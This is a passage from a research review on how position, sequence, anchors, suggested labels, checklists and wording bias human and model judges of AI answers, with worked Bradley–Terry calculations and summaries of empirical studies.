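The difficulty of the comparisons explains part of the disagreement. A slight preference for the left can decide a close comparison but seldom makes a much worse answer win. Wu and Aji's crowd workers found few comparisons easy. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The crowd's ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major factual errors only 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The experts' ratings imply 83%. Because the crowd workers could barely tell these answers apart, position could sway them more easily.

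Measured consistency also depends on the response options. Watts and colleagues' raters could declare a tie, while Koo and colleagues' workers had to choose a winner. A rater who sees no difference can answer "tie" in both orders and count as consistent, but if she has to choose, she may pick a different answer each time. The gap between over 90% consistency in one study and 60–80% in the other therefore need not reflect a difference in position bias. However, a tie option doesn't fully explain the differences between studies, since Wu and Aji also offered one.

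Comparing these studies does not suggest that longer answers produce stronger order effects. Wu and Aji reported an order effect with answers of about 50 or 100 words, whereas Watts and colleagues allowed up to 300 words and found little effect. Length is still a plausible cause, because a tired rater may read the first long answer carefully and skim the second, but none of these studies tested this by varying length.

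Order may matter more when there are more answers to choose from. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied a change at Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people answer each other's questions. In August 2009 the sites began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. When older answers came first, readers were up to 30% more likely to choose them than under random order. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so pairs, the usual format for preference data, may be less affected by order than long lists. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

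The studies also required different amounts of effort. Watts and colleagues' raters received training, worked on a smartphone, recorded a spoken reason for each verdict and took about five minutes per comparison. Wu and Aji's workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, which prevented instant clicking but did not ensure that they read the answers. Koo and colleagues' workers clicked one button to reveal answer A and another to reveal answer B, so they saw the answers in a fixed order. They also saw each pair twice within a set of 30 comparisons, and anyone who recognised a pair could repeat their earlier choice, which would make the position effect look smaller.

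How quickly an answer appears on the screen can also change whether it wins. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes under both kinds of display, and the same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually but 29% when they appeared almost at once. Many of these texts answered short, frequently repeated questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other prompts. If an interface regularly loaded the left-hand answer faster, a developer could mistake the effect of speed for a preference about position.

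None of the studies measured raters' expectations, so their results cannot show whether a moving reference point contributes to order effects. The direction of an effect would not show this either, because a moving reference point can favour the first answer or the second.

### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

The standard Bradley–Terry model leaves out position, but one more number can represent it. Let γ be the advantage of the left-hand place, measured on the same scale as the scores. The chance that the left-hand answer wins is then

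$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + \gamma)$$

A positive γ raises the left-hand answer's chance of winning, and a negative γ lowers it. At γ = 0 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers are equally good, γ = 1 gives the left-hand one a 73% chance of winning.

Suppose one answer truly leads by 1 and γ = 1. The better answer wins with probability σ(1 + 1) = 88% on the left and σ(1 − 1) = 50% on the right. If each placement is equally likely, it wins 69% of the time, instead of the 73% it would win without a position effect. A developer who ignores position and applies the ordinary formula to the 69% will infer a lead of

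$$\log \frac{0.69}{0.31} \approx 0.80$$

The table repeats the calculation for other leads, with γ = 1 throughout.

| True lead | Wins on the left | Wins on the right | Average | Average if γ = 0 | Inferred lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 3.58 |

When the order is random, the better answer wins more than half the time on average for any fixed γ, even if it usually loses when placed on the right, as in the first row. With a fixed order, the worse answer can win more often. If a developer always put a new model's answers on the left, the new model would win 73% of comparisons with an equally good rival.

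But even with random ordering, the preference looks weaker than it is. The rater's errors favour neither answer overall, so they add noise, much as a lower rationality parameter κ would. In the main example, the worse answer wins 31% of verdicts instead of 27%, and a developer needs roughly 60% more verdicts to identify the better answer with the same confidence. Most datasets hold only one verdict per pair, with none for the opposite order, so a pair's label may only record which answer was on the left.

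The understatement can also vary between kinds of answers. Suppose γ is 0 for short answers and 2 for long ones, and the better answer leads by 1 in both groups. With random ordering, the inferred lead is 1 for short answers but only 0.45 for long ones. A reward model trained on these verdicts would reward the same improvement less in a long answer.

If the developer records which side each answer was on, she can recover the true lead. In the main example, the better answer's log-odds of winning are 2 on the left and 0 on the right. Half their sum gives the true lead, 1, and half their difference gives γ, also 1. This works for raters who share the same γ, but not for a rater who always presses left, because her verdicts contain no information about the answers. If one rater in ten does this and the others have no bias, the lead inferred under random ordering falls from 1 to 0.89.

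The average γ in the human studies appears to be below 1. If all of Koo and colleagues' pairs had been evenly matched, the upper limit of 60% for the favoured position would imply a γ of about 0.4, which would shrink a lead of 1 only to 0.96. Chen and colleagues' figures are consistent with a γ of zero. When two answers are shown in random order, position therefore probably reduces accuracy only slightly on average, unless the task is very hard or the interface makes it easy to submit a verdict without reading.

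### Model judges

Language models now do much of the judging that people once did, and many show larger position effects than people do. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to twelve model judges, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same on average. The judges chose the first position in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second position in both orders 4.2% of the time. The strongest judges had almost no net preference for either position, while some small judges had a large preference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found that the effect depends on the model. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order lowered one small judge's accuracy on a benchmark from 75.8% to 29.6%. Randomizing the order during training does not always prevent position effects.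 *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on randomly ordered pairs that still preferred the first reply in 75.8% of them.

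## Does a verdict depend on the answers seen before it?

A rater has usually judged other answers before she sees the two on her screen, so their order is only part of her context. The earlier answers may come from the previous item in her queue, the previous turn of the same conversation, or an earlier model she was used to. The evidence is best for queues, where it includes experiments that vary what people see first. For conversations, the closest evidence comes from people who score translated documents sentence by sentence, and there seems to be no direct test with chatbot turns. The evidence below on changes of model is indirect, because it comes from synthetic speech, machine translation and research ideas.

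### Five explanations and their patterns

A verdict might also depend on its place in the sequence for reasons other than contrast and assimilation. A rater who expects an even mix of verdicts may lean towards "false" after calling three statements true, because a fourth "true" seems unlikely. Psychologists call this the gambler's fallacy. A rater who doesn't yet know how good or bad the items get may hold back her extreme scores until she has learned the range. She may also get tired, or better at the task, regardless of which items she has seen.

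| Explanation | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Contrast | An item scores lower after a good item than after a bad one |
| Assimilation | An item scores higher after a good item than after a bad one |
| Expecting an even mix | A label becomes less likely just after the rater has used it, especially after a run |
| Learning the range | Scores start close together and spread out, and depend on all the earlier items |
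| Fatigue or practice | Scores or accuracy change with time on the task, whatever the earlier items were |

These patterns overlap. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, interviewed an annotator who had scored texts on a scale from objective to subjective. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt inclined to look for signs of objectivity and to rate the next text as more objective. This could be contrast or a feeling that an objective text was due.

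### The previous item in the queue

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these patterns in four existing datasets. They predicted each verdict from the one before it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here Y_t is a worker's verdict on item t, G_t is a trusted verdict on the same item, and ε_t is random error. If earlier items have no influence, β₁ is zero. Assimilation makes it positive, while contrast and the expectation of an even mix make it negative. The analysis of yes-or-no tasks used a logistic version of the formula.

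Two of the datasets had negative coefficients. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other they judged which of two events happened first. After Mathur and colleagues removed workers who had given the same label throughout, β₁ was −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. For an item with an even chance of a given label, having just used that label lowers the chance to 45% in the first task and 38% in the second. Removing those workers could itself make the coefficients negative, but they were similar (−0.17 and −0.57) when the researchers instead selected workers for accuracy.

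The task about events resembles preference labelling, since the worker chooses between two options on every screen. A rater who behaved the same way would be less likely to pick the left-hand answer after picking the left-hand one in the previous pair. If the developer randomly assigns answers to the left or right, this habit favours neither model, but it still makes individual labels less reliable.

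The third dataset showed assimilation. Workers scored translations in batches of 100 on a 100-point slider, and they gave a translation a slightly higher score after a good one. Among reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers rejected for scoring poorly, it raised the next by 0.19. In the fourth dataset, workers rated the emotions in news headlines, and there was no clear effect once the researchers excluded workers who disagreed with the experts. Workers gave six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next rating of the same emotion, which may have weakened the influence of the previous headline.

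Fatigue is a poor explanation for the translation result. It might lead a worker to score all late items lower, but it would not make her score for one item depend on the quality of the item just before it. Mathur and colleagues also controlled for position in the batch, and the coefficient didn't change. Assimilation among reliable workers did shrink with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last.

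The small coefficient probably understates the effect. All the workers on a batch saw the translations in the same order, and the researchers used the workers' average score as the trusted verdict, so that verdict included any bias the workers shared. In a simpler comparison, which gave a larger figure, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12. Adding raters who see the same order therefore doesn't remove the bias, but giving each rater a separate random order turns it into noise that averages out.

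*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports contrast in the same kind of work. Professional translators scored up to four translations of a document on one screen, and the researchers compared scores for the same translation beside stronger and weaker neighbours. A stronger neighbour lowered the score by about 0.5 points out of 100. That is far smaller than the average difference of 8 to 14 points between two scores the same translator gave the same translation. Contrast may have stayed small because the form described what each band of scores meant and translators could change earlier scores.

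### Drift over a session

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied how a tweet's position in the queue, rather than the tweet just before it, affected its label. They had 908 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The tweets came in random batches of 50, and 15 people labelled each batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

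People would produce this decline if they grew used to strong language, or if they became bored and stopped looking for problems. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom, because the differences between five versions of the form did not fit their predictions about context. Their design cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who labelled a batch saw the same order, so no tweet appeared after different predecessors. The 44,550 labels also cover only 3,000 placements, so chance differences between early and late tweets may explain part of the slopes.

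Hidden repeats are a cleaner check on drift, because the same rater scores the same item twice. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, repeated ten translations in each batch of 100, at least 40 judgments apart. About 99% of reliable workers showed no significant change in their average score. But with so few repeats per batch, a test on one worker could easily miss a small change.

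Drift can also happen between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked uses of antithesis in research papers as annoying or not. For papers from 2026, the share one annotator marked annoying was flat within each batch but jumped from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. A developer who checks only for gradual drift within a session would miss such a jump.

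People sometimes change their verdict on a repeated comparison for reasons unrelated to the answers they saw before it, so a test for sequence effects needs a baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. If a researcher showed the same pairs after excellent answers and then after poor ones, a change in a third of the verdicts would not be evidence of a sequence effect. More verdicts would have to change than in ordinary repeats, or they would have to change in a consistent direction.

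### Learning the range

In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) ran experiments that controlled the whole sequence. Workers saw circles of different sizes one at a time, without being able to go back, and said which tenth of the full set each belonged to, from the smallest 10% to the largest. The task has a correct answer, so it isolates errors that come from the sequence rather than from differences in taste.

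In the main experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers seeing each of the 120 possible orders. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored higher, so scores began close together and spread out. Every circle appeared equally often in every position, so differences between the circles cannot explain the change. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because judging five circles takes little effort and tired workers should become worse at telling them apart. Even the first circle's score depended somewhat on its size, probably because workers had seen example shapes in the instructions and knew the size of their screens.

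People who judge search results have shown similar caution. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes earlier research in which assessors avoided giving extreme scores to the first documents, apparently to save those scores for later. The assessors underrated the most relevant documents when these came first. In another experiment, the relevance of the first documents affected later scores, but people could adjust their standards as they saw more varied documents.

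Practice alone could make scores spread out, so Wang and Pananjady also varied the range of circle sizes. They gave 50 workers ten circles each. The last five were always large, while the first five were small for half the workers and large for the rest. Both groups had equal practice by the sixth circle, but the last five scored an average of 8.99 out of 10 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. The second group had given the same five large circles an average of 7.94 when they first saw them, so their scores fell only part of the way to 5.5, the correct average for their full set.

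The researchers instructed workers to judge each circle relative to the set, so a change of scale was partly a response to the instructions. A rater whose guideline defines each score should adjust less. But if the guideline only labels scores "good" or "poor", she needs a standard from elsewhere, and the answers she has already seen are an obvious source.

### A model of sequential scores, and a correction

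Wang and Pananjady propose a simple formula for scores in a queue. Let r_t be the rank of item t among the items so far, with 1 for the worst. The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{r_t}{t+1}$$

The first item always gets ½, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets ⅔ if it is better than the first and ⅓ if it is worse. As the queue grows, an item's score approaches its true standing in the whole population.

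Scoring like this isn't careless. If every order is equally likely, r_t/(t+1) is the estimate of an item's final standing with the smallest expected squared error, given only the ranking so far. But sensible scores can still put items in the wrong order. Suppose the circles appear in this sequence, with 1 the smallest and 5 the largest:

| Position | True rank | Rank so far | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
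| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score. Wang and Pananjady showed this sequence to 50 workers and then asked them which of the two circles was larger. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had given scores that contradicted their answer. When the researchers swapped the first and last circles, so that the last was the smallest, 49 of 50 workers scored the two in the right order. Other formulas have the same problem. With four or more items, any rule that scores each item only by its position and its rank among the items seen so far, and gives higher ranks higher scores at each position, will misorder some sequence even if the rater makes no random errors.

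The correction reverses the formula. For each score, the algorithm finds the rank among the items seen so far that best explains that score, and inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. In the example, the last score of 0.33 corresponds to 2/6, so the last circle goes second from the bottom, above the first one. The algorithm can also account for experience by assuming that the rater had seen n₀ items before she started, which replaces t + 1 with n₀ + t + 1. A large n₀ leaves the raw ranking almost unchanged.

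The correction improved the rankings in the memory experiment. In the experiment with ten circles, it helped only when the researchers assumed 5 or 10 earlier items, and with n₀ = 0 it overcorrected. In the experiment with all 120 orders, it made the rankings worse, especially with a small n₀, because the raw scores were already fairly accurate on average. The method seems most useful when an unlucky order has distorted one person's scores. Developers who already randomize the queue may gain little, and they would need to estimate n₀ for each rater. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to decide what to inspect more closely, rather than to replace the raw scores.

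Range learning affects preference pairs less than it affects scores, because a new standard that lowers both scores in a pair equally leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. The probability changes only if the new standard also changes how much a given difference matters to the rater.

### Does any of this require loss aversion?

Contrast and range learning both suggest that the point of comparison moves. Loss aversion would further mean that a better previous answer lowers a score by more than one worse by the same amount raises it. In the earlier example with λ = 2.25, an answer of quality 7 was worth +2 to a rater who expected a 5 and −4.5 to one who expected a 9. The previous answer could set such expectations.

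To detect this asymmetry, a researcher has to show the same answer after previous answers of at least three quality levels. With only two, she can see that the score falls as the previous answer improves, but she can't tell whether a steeper fall comes from a higher λ or a stronger influence of the previous answer. She also has to choose an answer whose usual score isn't near either end of the scale. An answer that normally scores 9 out of 10 has little room to rise after a poor one, so the rater could look loss averse without being so.

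Wang and Pananjady used only two levels in their experiment with large and small circles, and their formula explains the direction of the result using only ranks. Zouhar and colleagues also compared stronger with weaker neighbours. The yes-or-no tasks are no better as tests, because deciding that one event happened before another is neither a gain nor a loss.

Mathur and colleagues' translation data do include three levels of predecessor (poor, middling and good), but a good predecessor raised the next score, whereas reference dependence predicts that it would lower it. Which predecessor had the larger effect also depended on how many workers' scores were averaged. With one worker's score per translation, a poor predecessor lowered the next score by 0.14 standard deviations relative to a middling one, while a good predecessor raised it by 0.03. With 15 workers' scores averaged, a poor predecessor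 lowered it by 0.03 and a good one raised it by 0.09. All of these results can be explained without a λ above 1, though none rules it out for raters of chatbot answers.

### The previous turn of a conversation

In a conversation, an earlier answer can affect the real quality of the next one. If a chatbot misinterprets a question and its next reply builds on that mistake, the second reply deserves a lower rating than it would in isolation. So a correlation between successive ratings doesn't by itself show bias.

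Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied annotators in an annual translation competition who scored documents one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100. Some annotators scored an identical translated sentence twice, once after the original translations of earlier sentences and once after deliberately damaged versions. The source text was the same both times. Scores tended to be slightly lower after the damaged versions, which is consistent with assimilation rather than contrast.

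The annotators may have carried their low opinion forward, or the sentence may have fit less well with the damaged text around it. Knowles and Lo cite earlier work on English–Russian subtitles, which found that in 7% of pairs of consecutive sentences, the translations looked good separately but were wrong together. For conversations, a better test would vary the quality of the first answer without changing anything the second answer relies on. For example, some annotators could read a clear first answer and others a rambling one with the same facts, and all of them would then rate the same second answer.

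Instructions also affect how much earlier turns should count in a rating. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) compares two five-point schemes for rating turns, only one of which requires annotators to keep track of how the dialogue has gone so far. The same low score for a turn could therefore be correct under one scheme and a mistake under the other.

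In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), people rated each turn of a conversation and then the conversation as a whole. The final rating was generally more strongly related to the ratings of later turns. The paper suggests this is because people remember recent turns better. Later turns might also matter more because they show whether the user got what she wanted. If a developer uses a final rating to reward every answer in a conversation, the early answers may get credit or blame that belongs to the last few.

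### The model a user was accustomed to

People who get used to a better model may start to mark down answers they once liked. Speech researchers have seen something like this with synthetic voices. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 systems on a five-point scale, then had new listeners rate only the better systems, in progressively smaller groups. In the smallest group, the top 11, the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points less than in the full test. Five of the 11 were recordings of natural speech, so the competition was very strong.

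High scores remained more common than low ones, so listeners did not stretch their scores evenly over the scale. But a narrow range made small differences easier to see. The original test had found two statistically significant differences between pairs of these 11 systems, and the new one found 25. Cooper and Yamagishi also describe earlier research in which three systems from 2013 scored a full point lower when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones. Their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

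These experiments changed the range within a single test, so they do not show that months of hearing better voices raise a listener's standards. Cooper and Yamagishi note that published scores for the well-known system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, but they warn that the tests differed in listeners, sentences and training data.

If chatbot users' standards do rise, ratings from different periods will not be comparable. Suppose users give an old model an average of 4.0, but would give the same answers 3.0 after a year of using better models. A new model that is half a point better would then get 3.5 and look worse than its predecessor. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings would learn to score the older answers higher.

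Standards need not rise, however. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system, and the seventh, written by people, was the same in both rounds. The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, whereas it should have fallen if seeing AI ideas had raised the researchers' standards. The 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the score may not have changed at all. The quality of the ideas rated just before the repeated one had no significant effect on its score either.

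Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the AI system's selection of ideas to match the first round of ratings. The apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's score. That correction was noisy because it relied on one idea per person, and an individual's score would have to move by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that the change was real.

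Graham and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same workers score translations from the best systems of 2007 and 2012 in shared batches, without telling them which translations came from which year. They also had one current system translate both years' test texts to adjust for any difference in difficulty. They estimated an average improvement of 10 points out of 100 over the five years. A developer could do the same by mixing stored answers from a retired model into the queue for its replacement. Raters would then judge both models by the same current standard, though seeing the better answers might make the old ones look worse to them than they did to the people who first used them.

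## Do anchors and wording shift what raters approve?

Besides the answers, raters usually see other information, which may include an automatic grade, a suggested label or a list of faults to look for. The question they answer can also be worded in different ways. Psychologists have good evidence that numbers and wording change people's judgments in general, and annotators often adopt a model's suggestions. The evidence that rewording alone changes verdicts on AI content is much weaker, although a recent paper makes strong claims about it.

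### The original experiments and their replications

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported similar experiments with prices. They asked students whether they would buy goods such as wine for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Attempts to repeat the price experiments have had mixed results, and some researchers found much weaker effects.

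Anchoring of factual estimates has replicated better. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, the researchers gave one group a figure that was clearly too high and another a figure that was clearly too low, then asked both to estimate a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest. Across four questions, the two groups' estimates differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and the difference was significant in every sample. The original study reported a difference of 0.93 but used a different design. People may also take a figure from an experimenter as a hint, unlike a number from a wheel.

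The disease problem also replicated, at about half its original strength (0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13). If the two groups were equal in size, their rates of choosing the safe programme differed by at most 29 percentage points, versus 50 in Kahneman and Tversky's version.

A survey question from 1941 is closer to a rating instruction. When interviewers asked Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When they asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. In a replication, Klein and colleagues report an effect of 1.96, three times the original. Their test statistic implies a gap of nearly 70 percentage points, which is hard to believe. A gap that large could arise if the analysis compared "yes" answers to both questions, because anyone with a consistent opinion says yes to one and no to the other. The replication is therefore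 weak evidence about the size of the effect.

Approval can also depend on who people think wrote a text. In the same project, people agreed more with a quotation when they thought George Washington had said it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations. A developer who tells raters which company's model wrote each answer might see a similar shift.

Subtler cues had no effect in the replications. Pictures of the American flag didn't make people more conservative, and a faint image of money behind a questionnaire didn't change their support for the social system. The replications therefore support the claim that anchors and wording can change judgments when people read them as part of the question, but not the broader claim that any passing cue can.

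Most people don't know the exact height of Everest, so a suggested number can shift their estimates a lot. A rater has the answer in front of her, so an anchor should matter less when she can easily tell that the answer is wrong than when the answer concerns an unfamiliar drug or a long piece of code.

### Labels suggested by a model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchors on a labelling task with no single right answer. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, one saw the same list with a note that it came from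 AI, and one saw them already highlighted on the form. Five workers labelled each excerpt under each condition.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also applied. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Workers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
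| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three votes, how the labels were presented made little difference, and workers adopted most of them even when told they came from AI. Verdicts were unanimous most often when the labels were highlighted in advance. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a somewhat weaker effect, with 65% of its labels getting at least three votes.

Majority voting can make a shift in individual judgments look larger. Suppose five workers independently decide whether to apply a suggested label. If each worker's probability of applying it rises from 45% to 70%, the chance that at least three of them do rises from 41% to 84%, which is close to the observed change. Schroeder and colleagues found more unanimous verdicts than this calculation predicts, probably because some labels were much more obvious than others. Because majority voting can amplify the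 shift, adding more raters doesn't correct it when all of them see the same suggestion.

The suggestions also made the models look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average when the control group's majority labels counted as correct. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when labels from workers who had seen its suggestions counted as correct. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

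Conclusions about the conversations could also change. "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts in the control condition and to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's list.

It is less clear that the workers' judgments got worse. There were no expert labels to compare them with, and agreement among unaided workers was only low to moderate. A worker who has to remember 20 labels will miss some, so a suggestion may remind her of one she would accept on reflection. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, and they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They did not save time, though this may be because they also had to rate the suggestions. The experiment is strong evidence that suggestions change labels, but it can't show whether they do so by misleading workers or by reminding them of labels that fit.

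People resisted many bad suggestions on a task with correct answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

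Deference to the AI does not fully explain the low figure. For another table, the suggested value was correct but technically confusing, and only 21% of people accepted it. The rest would have been right if they had trusted the suggestion. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment also can't show how many of the errors people would have made unaided.

Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Both groups treated the next seven suggestions similarly, so a good or bad start did not set a lasting level of trust. Participants' existing attitudes mattered more, as those who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. When participants had to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected slightly fewer. Their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected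 fewer correct values.

### Suggested verdicts and reference answers

Neither experiment showed raters a suggested quality score, a suggested winner or a reference answer, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy. A suggested winner would change the Bradley–Terry probability for a pair of answers, but a suggested score that raised both answers' scores by the same amount would not.

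Suppose an automatic judge recommends one of two answers, and this adds 1 to the score the rater acts on for that answer. If the answers are equally good and the judge always recommends the longer one, the rater will choose the longer one 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score longer answers one point higher. Randomly placing the answers on the left or right would not help, because the judge would recommend the longer answer wherever it appeared. The human verdicts would contain the judge's bias, even though they would look like independent evidence.

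A high suggested score acts as an anchor that pulls verdicts up, while an excellent reference answer may become the rater's reference point and make the answer being judged look worse. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing raters the same answer with a high score, a low score, a strong reference, a weak reference, or neither a score nor a reference. Without the last group, she couldn't tell whether the high score had raised verdicts or the low score had reduced them.

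Raters can also learn from a reference answer. If it contains a fact that the other answer gets wrong, they may rate that answer lower because they now notice the error. To rule this out, the experimenter would need a reference that is better written but contains no new information.

### Checklists and confident answers

Even without a numeric anchor, a list of errors may change what raters notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this on 900 texts, which included answers from four language models and reference texts from the original datasets. One group of raters scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and unjustified refusal, and then gave an overall score.

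Almost every kind of error was more strongly linked to the overall score in the group that had used the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist had primed the raters. But the link would tend to be stronger in this group even if the checklist had no effect, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. If one of them misread a sentence, the mistake could affect both. The other group's scores came from people who had not marked any errors, so differences between the two sets of people would weaken the link.

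Raters may also have marked more errors in an answer because they had already decided it was bad. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

Average scores barely moved, from 3.65 without the checklist to 3.59 with it. Falcon 40B's score changed the most, falling by 0.13, and it lost first place to MPT 30B. The reference texts dropped from third to last. Chance could explain such small changes, but they illustrate how a checklist could alter a ranking without making raters harsher overall.

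A better test would be to give a third group the checklist, ask them only for overall scores, and then compare both sets of scores with errors marked by other people. If the effect remained, it would not necessarily be a bias, because a rater who is reminded to check facts may give accuracy more weight, and the developer may want that. The preferred response in a pair could change because raters weighted the responses' qualities differently, without any shift in a reference point.

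The wording of an answer can also hide errors. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, without showing raters these instructions. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers.

| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
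| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so this is not a pure framing effect. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Even so, a difference in content can't explain why the crowdworkers' ranking was the reverse of the researchers'. A confident tone is part of the answer, unlike an anchor on the rating form, so a reward model can learn to reward it directly.

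### Verdicts without a preference behind them

If wording or context can change a verdict, the rater may not have had a settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether raters have settled preferences before deciding how to combine their verdicts. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that these people had answered without having a stable attitude.

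Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task, the scale or the answer | Fix the form or screen the raters |
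| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, even if it is not fully settled | Use it for training |

They propose to tell these apart by repeating items, rewording them, swapping the order of answers and comparing verdicts on related items. But consistent ratings may still fail to measure what the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test, even if the developer meant "kind" or "practical".

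One objection is that statistical models already handle unstable verdicts. If a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score about 1.1 higher than B's, which seems a fair description of a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not when the rater has no preference or when the verdict varies with something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

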